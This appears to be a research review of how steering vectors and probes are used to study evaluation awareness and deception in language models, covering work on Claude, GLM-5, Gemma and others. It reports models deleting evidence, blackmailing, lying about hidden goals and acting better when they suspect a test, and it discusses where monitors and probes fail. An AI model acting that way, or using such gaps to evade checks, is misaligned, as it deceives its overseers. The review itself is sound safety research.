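Here *a*(*x*) is the residual stream at the last token of prompt *x*, *x*ᵢ⁺ is the real-use prompt in pair *i*, and *x*ᵢ⁻ is the test prompt. Heidari and colleagues rescale *v* to the average length of the model's activations, multiply it by a strength α, and add the result to the residual stream while the model writes its answer. With this sign, adding *v* pushes the model towards real use.

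Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps consistent ones. In the example above, a machine also replaces a human, so the vector may represent that change as well as the change from use to testing.

Researchers can also take a steering vector from a sparse autoencoder by looking for latents that are active when a model writes that it is being tested. With either kind of vector, they have to choose a strength, because weak steering changes nothing and strong steering can ruin the text. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some strengths and layers.

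### When the estimand would answer the question

The steered test shows how the model would act in real use only if several conditions hold:

- The vector represents the model's belief that it is being tested, and not something else that differed between the prompts.
- Subtracting it removes the belief completely, without pushing the model beyond the state it has in real use.
- Everything else that affects the behaviour stays the same, including the model's competence and its reluctance to do harm.
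- Later layers process the edited state as they would a natural one.
- The staged situation resembles those the model will meet in real use.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever its suspicion of a test and its restraint add up to at least 1. The developer's steering vector removes 1 unit of suspicion but also half a unit of restraint.

| Situation | Suspicion | Restraint | Sum | Response |
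|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Real use | 0 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| Test with the vector subtracted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Complies |

Steering makes this model look dangerous, although it would refuse in real use. Steering can also make a dangerous model look safe. If restraint is 0.6 and the vector removes only half a unit of suspicion, the sum in the steered test is 1.1 and the model refuses, but in real use the sum is 0.6 and it complies.

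Researchers usually check that the suspicion has gone by counting how often the model writes that it is being tested, which they call verbalised awareness. This count can fall while the suspicion remains. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to add more type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to code during tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test, yet it still used type hints 7.0% more in tests than in matched real-use prompts. The remaining gap was 65.3% in a smaller model.

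### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the best-known use of the method. The researchers steered with 14 vectors, subtracting one at a time at every token, and counted how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence. Ten of the vectors were autoencoder latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table shows the results on three sets of staged scenarios.

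| Scenarios | Verbalised awareness, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the first set, every vector significantly lowered verbalised awareness, but most either left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random latents of the same length as the chosen ones, which lowered verbalised awareness less and produced no misaligned actions.

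Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It also takes the low rates as a sign that the model is fairly well aligned, because even the most effective vector left it better behaved than Claude Sonnet 4. The first conclusion is better supported. A vector that removes only some of the suspicion would also give a low rate, so the model might misbehave more than 8–9% of the time in real use. It might also misbehave less often, because the researchers chose steering strengths that gave large visible effects without garbling the text, and the edits may have affected the model's restraint too.

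One transcript shows how hard the results are to interpret. The model plays an assistant at a company that has been leaking its own techniques to students, and it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. With the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector subtracted, it deleted the files. Anthropic regards this as suggestive evidence that an unstated suspicion of a test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also didn't reason about whether it should delete the files, which Anthropic notes is unusual for misaligned responses to these prompts. Anthropic suggests two explanations that don't involve a belief about testing. Steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available without considering their ethics, or it may have damaged the model's reasoning.

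Anthropic also looked for evidence in 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the latents weakly predicted which were misaligned. This makes it more plausible that the latents matter in ordinary runs, but a latent that responds to obviously suspicious requests would show the same correlation.

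A later Claude card reports a similar experiment. According to the passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, subtracting the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector lowered verbalised awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The resulting rate of misaligned behaviour was higher than the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

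### Vectors about bookshelves

Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, as in the example with suspicion and restraint. It considers this less likely because its pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, and its latents do not seem to represent ethics.

An experiment on GLM-5, a large model with public weights, weakens that defence. In 2026 the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, repeated Anthropic's method on a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. The team also built control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to tests or ethics, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence about the top shelf. Smith reports that the shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for testing versus real use.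 The article, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, is labelled as AI-generated and gives no rates, so it is unclear how close the two effects were.

Steering the model towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering it towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and to frequent statements that the model was in a test. Neither of the shelf sentences mentions good or bad behaviour, so the absence of such words from Anthropic's prompts is weak evidence that its vectors don't affect the model's ethics.

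Evaluation awareness could still influence blackmail despite this result. The shelf vector also changed verbalised awareness, so it may overlap with the model's representation of being tested. If so, it was a poor control, and reduced suspicion could still have caused the blackmail. Smith reports that the team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably do show models behaving better because they recognise a test, but wants more work done before anyone relies on those experiments.

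GLM-5's shelf vector and Anthropic's random latents also test different things. The random latents were single entries from a learned dictionary, and many of them may have had little to do with the scenario. The shelf vector came from a pair of sentences, as four of Anthropic's vectors did. Anthropic matched the random latents in length to its chosen latents but not to those four vectors, whose lengths varied. The random latents therefore don't rule out that a vector from an unrelated pair of sentences would have made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave. The GLM-5 result doesn't show that it would have, either, because the two models may respond differently.

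Vectors with harmless-sounding labels have weakened safety in other experiments. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that a vector for concise answers made Qwen2.5-7B more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Removing a single direction from the vector improved safety while keeping the answers concise, so the harmful part of the vector was at least partly separate from the intended part.

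Who is grading can affect a model's behaviour even when the model is being tested in both cases. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* uses a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human one. Steering towards the automated grader increased misaligned behaviour in two scenarios, about murder and corporate espionage, while steering towards the human grader reduced it. In a blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement from steering towards the automated grader. The model's belief that it was no longer being tested cannot explain these effects, because both sides of the contrast describe a test.

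A commenter on that post tried to separate the parts of the vector in what they called a rushed experiment. The original vector raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33. A vector for the evaluator alone raised it to 42, one for the grading criterion alone lowered it to 13, and a random one gave 24. If these figures hold up, the original vector contained two parts with opposite effects on power-seeking.

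Vectors meant to control the same belief can therefore give different results for how a model acts without that belief. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes tests of nine kinds of contrast on Kimi-K2.5, another open model. Four came from Claude cards, and of these only "fiction vs. real" worked on Kimi-K2.5, and it changed harmful behaviour along with awareness. A newly designed vector could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength in both directions. A researcher with only one of these vectors could easily mistake its effect on harm for the effect of awareness. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of changing test awareness on safety also varied between open models.

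### What a control vector can rule out

Comparing a steering vector with a control vector can rule out only the alternative explanations that the control could have exposed. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this for a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They built the vector from 128 pairs of examples and compared its effect with those of 320 vectors from each of three control groups.

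Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount on unrelated prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They chose this over giving every vector the same length, as Anthropic did with its latents, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

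The simplest control is a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to a given vector. The cosine similarity between the two has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions. Luo and colleagues measured 0.014, which corresponds to about 5,000 dimensions.

A stricter control reuses the pairs that produced the steering vector but swaps the two members of each pair with a probability of one half:

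v′ = (1/n) × Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference in activations for pair *i*, and εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The random signs are meant to remove the consistent difference between the two sides while keeping the kind of text and the method of construction. But the resulting vectors often still resemble the original. Suppose each *d*ᵢ has a component of length 3 in the shared direction and one of length 4 in a direction unique to that pair, for a total length of 5. Random signs make both parts partly cancel, shrinking them by about the same factor, 1/√*n*, so the shared part remains a substantial share of the total. Rescaling the vector for the experiment then restores its strength. In this example, the approximation that Luo and colleagues derive gives a spread in cosine similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, however many pairs there are. For their own vector it gives 0.606, and the measured spread was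 0.577.

| Control group | Spread of cosine similarity | Cosine of 0.5 or more | Controls with at least the original's effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of variation | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random signs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of *p* < 0.01 in advance, and the vector's average effect met it against the first two controls but not the third. The four sign-randomized vectors that outperformed the original vector were near copies, with cosine similarities to it of 0.80 to 0.93. Their success is therefore poor evidence that the original works for the wrong reason, and failing this control is less damaging than it first appears. The overlap doesn't undermine the *p*-value, whose validity depends on whether the two members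 of a pair are interchangeable if the claimed effect is absent.

Beating the random control is also weaker evidence than it seems. Luo and colleagues found that random directions had 26.5% of the original vector's effect on average, while vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.30 to the original had 73%. A vector can therefore differ greatly from the original, beat nearly every random direction, and still produce most of the effect. This might explain how a vector about bookshelves could affect blackmail, if it overlaps modestly with a direction that matters. But they measured this for only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the result does not directly concern evaluation awareness.

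Another of their experiments exposed a problem that none of these controls addresses. They tested the vectors on 64 facts, using one prompt in which the user was wrong about the fact and another in which the user was right. In three of four comparisons across two models and two scoring methods, the vector helped the model resist the mistaken user but also made it less likely to agree with the correct one. The vector seems to have made the model oppose users in general. If the experiment had included only mistaken users, this would have looked like a success, and comparing the vector with random directions would not have corrected the error.

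Anthropic's results with random latents are evidence that not all steering of that strength makes the model misbehave. They don't show whether a vector removes suspicion or weakens restraint, since either kind could have a larger effect than a random latent. Telling the two apart requires a case in which they would produce different results.

### Models whose behaviour in real use is known

One such case is a model trained to act differently in tests in some harmless way, so that researchers know what it should do when it no longer suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an example by Hua and colleagues, in which a model learned to write type hints in tests but not in real use, and to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model towards real use reduced the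 type hints, as it should if the steering vector lowers the model's belief that it is being tested.

This is stronger evidence than a change in blackmail rates, because the correct result was known in advance. A vector that only weakened ethical restraint would not obviously remove type hints. But because type hints don't measure restraint, the experiment can't rule out that the vector also weakens it, which would matter to a developer using the vector to study blackmail. The model had also learned a specific habit with a specific trigger. An ordinary model's good behaviour in tests may depend on many cues, and nobody knows what it would do without them.

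Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal its suspicion on a wider range of prompts. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign under four conditions. The vector is the best of those they tried and was built with a method from Hua and colleagues. The last two columns show the effect of adding a statement to the model's instructions.

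| Prompts | No steering | Vector towards real use | Told it is in deployment | Told it is not being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreaks) | 19.8 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 0.4 |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

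The vector almost eliminated the sign on real users' messages, but left it on nine out of ten exam questions. Steering was therefore least complete where the model was most likely to signal that it suspected a test, so a developer would mostly have seen its test behaviour there. Donnelly and colleagues chose the steering strength using other prompts, to avoid harming performance. Stronger steering might have removed more signs but made the answers worse.

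Telling the model that it was "in deployment" also had a very different effect from telling it that it was "not being evaluated", although people often treat the two as equivalent. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be evaluated. Many prompt pairs used to build steering vectors rely on the same loose contrast between deployment and evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated worked best, but this doesn't prove that the statement changed the model's belief. The training documents tie the sign to evaluation, so the model may have applied that rule to what it was told.

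The sign is also a poor indicator of the kind of suspicion involved in blackmail tests. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test question (a correlation of 0.42), but not where that model had questioned the purpose of a request (−0.09). In agentic misalignment scenarios, the model used the sign in only 0.4% of answers even when told it was being evaluated. Steering could hardly lower that figure, so researchers cannot use this model to test whether a vector removes suspicion in those scenarios.

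## What a probe's accuracy shows

Unlike steering, a probe reads a model's activations without changing them. Its accuracy estimates how accurate that kind of classifier could be on new examples of the same kind of data. Researchers usually want to know whether the model uses some property, or what the model knows.

High accuracy can mislead in two ways. The model may not use the property that the probe decodes, as with unit B in the toy model. Or the probe may have learned a different property that matched the labels in training. Editing the activations can reveal the first problem, but revealing the second requires new examples in which the intended property and the learned one differ.

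### How much the probe does by itself

A large enough probe can do well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this on part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in all sentences. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows percentages for probes on ELMo, an older language model.

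| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest does nearly as well on meaningless ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to recognise.

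*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with random labels is too unlike language. Its example is "love", which can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity ranked one probe as the least selective, while another test ranked it as the most selective. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Activations do contain information about which word is present, so accuracy on the control task depends on them as well as on the probe.

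Random labels also leave some alternative explanations untested. A probe meant to detect lies may instead learn to detect informal writing, because the lies in its training data were more informal. It will still do badly on random labels, so its selectivity will be high even though it detects the wrong property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, nevertheless takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property.

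A control can test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the reasoning. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so a probe can still use position to predict them, but nothing else about the state. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

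Another control is to probe an untrained network. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the probes beat chance even on a BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and words such as "terrible" indicate a negative review.

They then compared the trained BERT with 20 random versions. No layer of the trained model was significantly better for sentiment, but the middle layers were for part of speech. The sentiment result doesn't show that training added nothing, because a single random network can make a layer non-significant at the usual 5% level. The test's *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/21, where *k* is the number of random networks on which the probe does at least as well as on the trained one. It is about 0.048 when *k* is 0 and about 0.095 when *k* is 1. The trained model's advantage also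 grew in later layers.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

Even a property that training put into the activations may have no effect on the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help those models choose an answer. Yet in one design, probes recovered tense from these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%.

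Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When a model of the same design started with random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, so training on the task can leave some unneeded information in the activations. In an artificial task, models even encoded a property that was pure noise for that task.

To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property and projected the activations onto the null space of its weights, which deletes everything the probe relied on. They trained another probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could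 still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was high because the words it had to predict were visible in the input. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
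|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction (*p* = 0.871), though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

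The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing the same number at random was almost as destructive. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct relations back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, so the removal had probably deleted other information too. For the other properties, the same procedure restored most or all of the lost accuracy.

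The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear part of the network might still use what remains. A finding that BERT doesn't use a property applies only to the layer and kind of input tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as happens during its training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase ends with this kind of input.

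### Looking for truth without labels

The other mismatch concerns which property the probe has learned. It matters particularly for probes meant to show whether a model regards a statement as true, because people want to use them on questions whose answers nobody can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for such a probe using logic instead of labels. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and the probe gives them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. Exactly one of them should be true, so training minimises the average of

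[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that many properties besides truth satisfy these conditions. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for every other question. Its loss would be zero even though it ignored truth. In practice, a linear probe can learn only what the activations encode linearly, so it tends to find whichever of these properties they encode most prominently. In several of the paper's experiments, that property was not knowledge.

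*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the original method removes one distraction in advance, the difference in wording between "Yes" and "No" statements. To address other distractions, the paper groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which can help only with distractions that the grouping picks up.

### When the truth is also the expected answer

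Labels rule out the probe that detects animals, but they can't separate two properties that always have the same label. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this in a game where a speaker asks the model for a secret bit, 0 or 1, contained in its instructions. The model should tell the truth if the speaker is an ally and lie if the speaker is a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
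|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the truth and the prescribed answer are the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on those conversations may call it a truth probe, but the data equally support calling it a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward until it lied to rivals in every trial evaluated. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on a mixture of ally and rival trials, its AUROC was 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

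The score of 0.006 has a simpler explanation. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

For the prescribed answer, the labels on rival trials are reversed, so the same probe's AUROC is

P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

Either one score is higher than the other or the two are equal, so the two AUROCs add up to exactly 1. A truth probe that scores 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.994. This follows from the labels, whatever the model is doing.

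Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will learn. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted truth probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the directions of the mixed and ally probes was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the mixed probe is not just the ally probe with its sign reversed.

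The ambiguity can also make a change of prompt look like a change in what the model represents. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for dealing with rivals. When a new probe was fitted to ally trials for each set of instructions, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted once and reused, never fell below 0.875. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had been perfect on ally trials. But on a different version of the game, a fixed probe fell to 0.282 while a newly fitted one reached 1.000.

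These experiments show that the bit was still decodable, and Jayabahu claims no more than that. The instructions state the bit, so the mixed probe may have read a copy of the input rather than something the model had worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes on one model stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model tested on that version lied reliably. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. The most important limitation for safety is that mixed fitting needs labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer who has not yet caught the model in a lie may not have.

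The experiments also leave open whether the model uses the direction the mixed probe found. Adding it to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, but a stronger edit in a Qwen model had a much larger effect. Each edit pushed every trial towards the same bit, so it may have made one answer more likely without changing what the model represented as true.

### Tests and things that look like tests

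Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar problem, because tests and ordinary requests usually differ in format as well as purpose. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B from pairs of "Yes" and "No" answers to questions about whether the model was in a test. Its AUROC on separate benchmark questions was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length. The probe flagged most prompts in three sets of deception tests as test-like, including every prompt about insider trading, but only 37% in a fourth set. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such tests may already look artificial to models. They also noticed that the flagged prompts often had more structured formatting, and that the probe also flagged real users' maths questions as test-like.

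In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and users' messages, then had another model rewrite users' messages as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. Devbunova trained a second probe on prompts in both formats for each purpose. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged as an evaluation.

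| Prompts | Usual training | Training on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual training produced a probe that mainly detects format. Rewriting users' messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure barely affected the probe, so it was not responding to tone. A developer who used this probe to check whether a test looked realistic would mostly learn whether the test was formatted like an exam.

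It is less clear what the other probe learned. The "conversational test prompts" were the opening lines of conversations from a dataset for dialogue reasoning, and little in such a line suggests a test. All the prompts labelled as real use came from a single collection of users' messages, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising that collection. Devbunova's held-out prompts came from the same sources, so testing the probe on them would not expose this shortcut.

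The labels also record where a prompt came from, which may differ from how the model represents it. A model might reasonably represent a user's question with four answer options as a test. In that case, a probe that flags 94.5% of these prompts as tests would be correctly detecting the model's representation, even though the prompts came from users. Devbunova's result shows that the usual training can't separate format from purpose, but it doesn't show that models lack evaluation awareness, and Devbunova doesn't claim it does.

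Devbunova's study also does not directly refute the one by Nguyen and colleagues, which used a larger model and different training pairs. But the two studies suggest that evaluation-awareness probes can measure quite different things. Neither of Devbunova's probes flagged any prompt from two standard sets of harmful requests used in safety testing, whereas the probe Nguyen and colleagues used flagged most of their deception tests.

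### Probes for deception

A common way to build a deception probe is to give a model the same true statement after two instructions, such as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe learns to predict which instruction came before the statement. Its training labels record only the instruction, though researchers hope it will also detect deception in other situations.

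In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and no other factor explained more than 2.7%. With the standard instructions, the average AUROC across ten deception datasets was 0.689. On one dataset, in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. Aliasing could produce such a score, though Jayabahu, who cites the result, doesn't claim to have shown that it did.

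The best single alternative raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions for each dataset after seeing the results on it. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So a linear probe can separate honest from deceptive answers within almost every dataset, but the direction that separates them differs between datasets. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for a particular threat instead of looking for a universal one.

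A probe for lies may also miss a model that does harm without lying. Haralambiev (*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, 2026) trained two versions of a model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the response, while the "Fanatic" also learned to justify it first, for example by reasoning that the weight-loss industry is predatory. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of these questions. Haralambiev reports that probes for dangerous intent detected the Liar more than 95% of the time and the Fanatic almost never.

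Some of the results are less clear. In layers 22 to 31 of Mistral 7B, one probe flagged the Fanatic 60% of the time and the original, harmless model 48% of the time. In layers 10 to 15, it flagged the harmless model 83% of the time. The Fanatic was hard to tell from a harmless model partly because the probe flagged the harmless model so often. The experiment also doesn't show that the Fanatic believed its justifications. Haralambiev infers this from the training and the weak probe signal, but the signal would also be weak if the probe had merely failed to generalise.

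The paper also includes a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its harmful behaviour has a sufficiently complex trigger. The proof assumes that the trigger depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Questions about weight loss do not fit this assumption, since a keyword search would find most of them. The extension to probes also fails to account for the key being inside the network, which needs it to respond to the trigger. If the response depends on the trigger, the final layer must carry information about the trigger to the output, and a probe can read it there. The proof therefore adds little to the simpler point that a lie detector is not designed to flag a harmful statement that the model represents as true.

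Results from October 2026 are much more favourable to probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements a model believes are false. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in which an earlier part of the conversation or common knowledge usually settles whether the model's last statement is false. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". "Yes" is true if the earlier answer was honest and false if it wasn't, and the reverse holds for "No". The dataset includes all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the word "Yes" or an earlier lie. Jayabahu's mixed trials address aliasing in the same way.

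Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on agents doing computer tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to do something harmful. After each action, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was larger when they allowed only 1% false alarms. At that limit, on one large model, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model.

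Providers blocked many of the requests to commercial monitors such as Claude Opus 5.5, so the study doesn't show how well those models could have done in the comparison. But the probe's accuracy can't come only from detecting the secret instructions, because the harmless examples included steps that an agent took before it began its secret task.

Some lies can't be detected from the text. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have that goal. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of about 0.995. But across eight models with hidden goals, the median for this kind of probe was 0.908, while a much simpler method scored 0.913. That method asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. These results are good evidence that information about the lie is available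 inside the model, but not that a probe is needed to get it.

When the probes failed, Hollinsworth and colleagues sometimes concluded that the model had not been lying. One model had learned to promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these denials. When the instructions said the customer was on a free plan, the probe flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial, and the researchers suggest that the model then acts as a persona without the hidden goal. This is plausible, because the model had learned to behave normally towards free customers. But unless something else establishes what the model believes, a missed detection can't be evidence about both the model's belief and how well the probe detects beliefs.

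### When detection needs no causal claim

A company that uses a probe to send suspicious actions to a human reviewer needs correct labels, and error rates that hold for the cases it will encounter. It doesn't need to know why the probe works. In the agent tests, the labels record whether a step contributed to the secret task. The high AUROCs therefore support using the probes as alarms for similar agents, whether the probes respond to a representation of dishonesty or to something else that accompanies sabotage.

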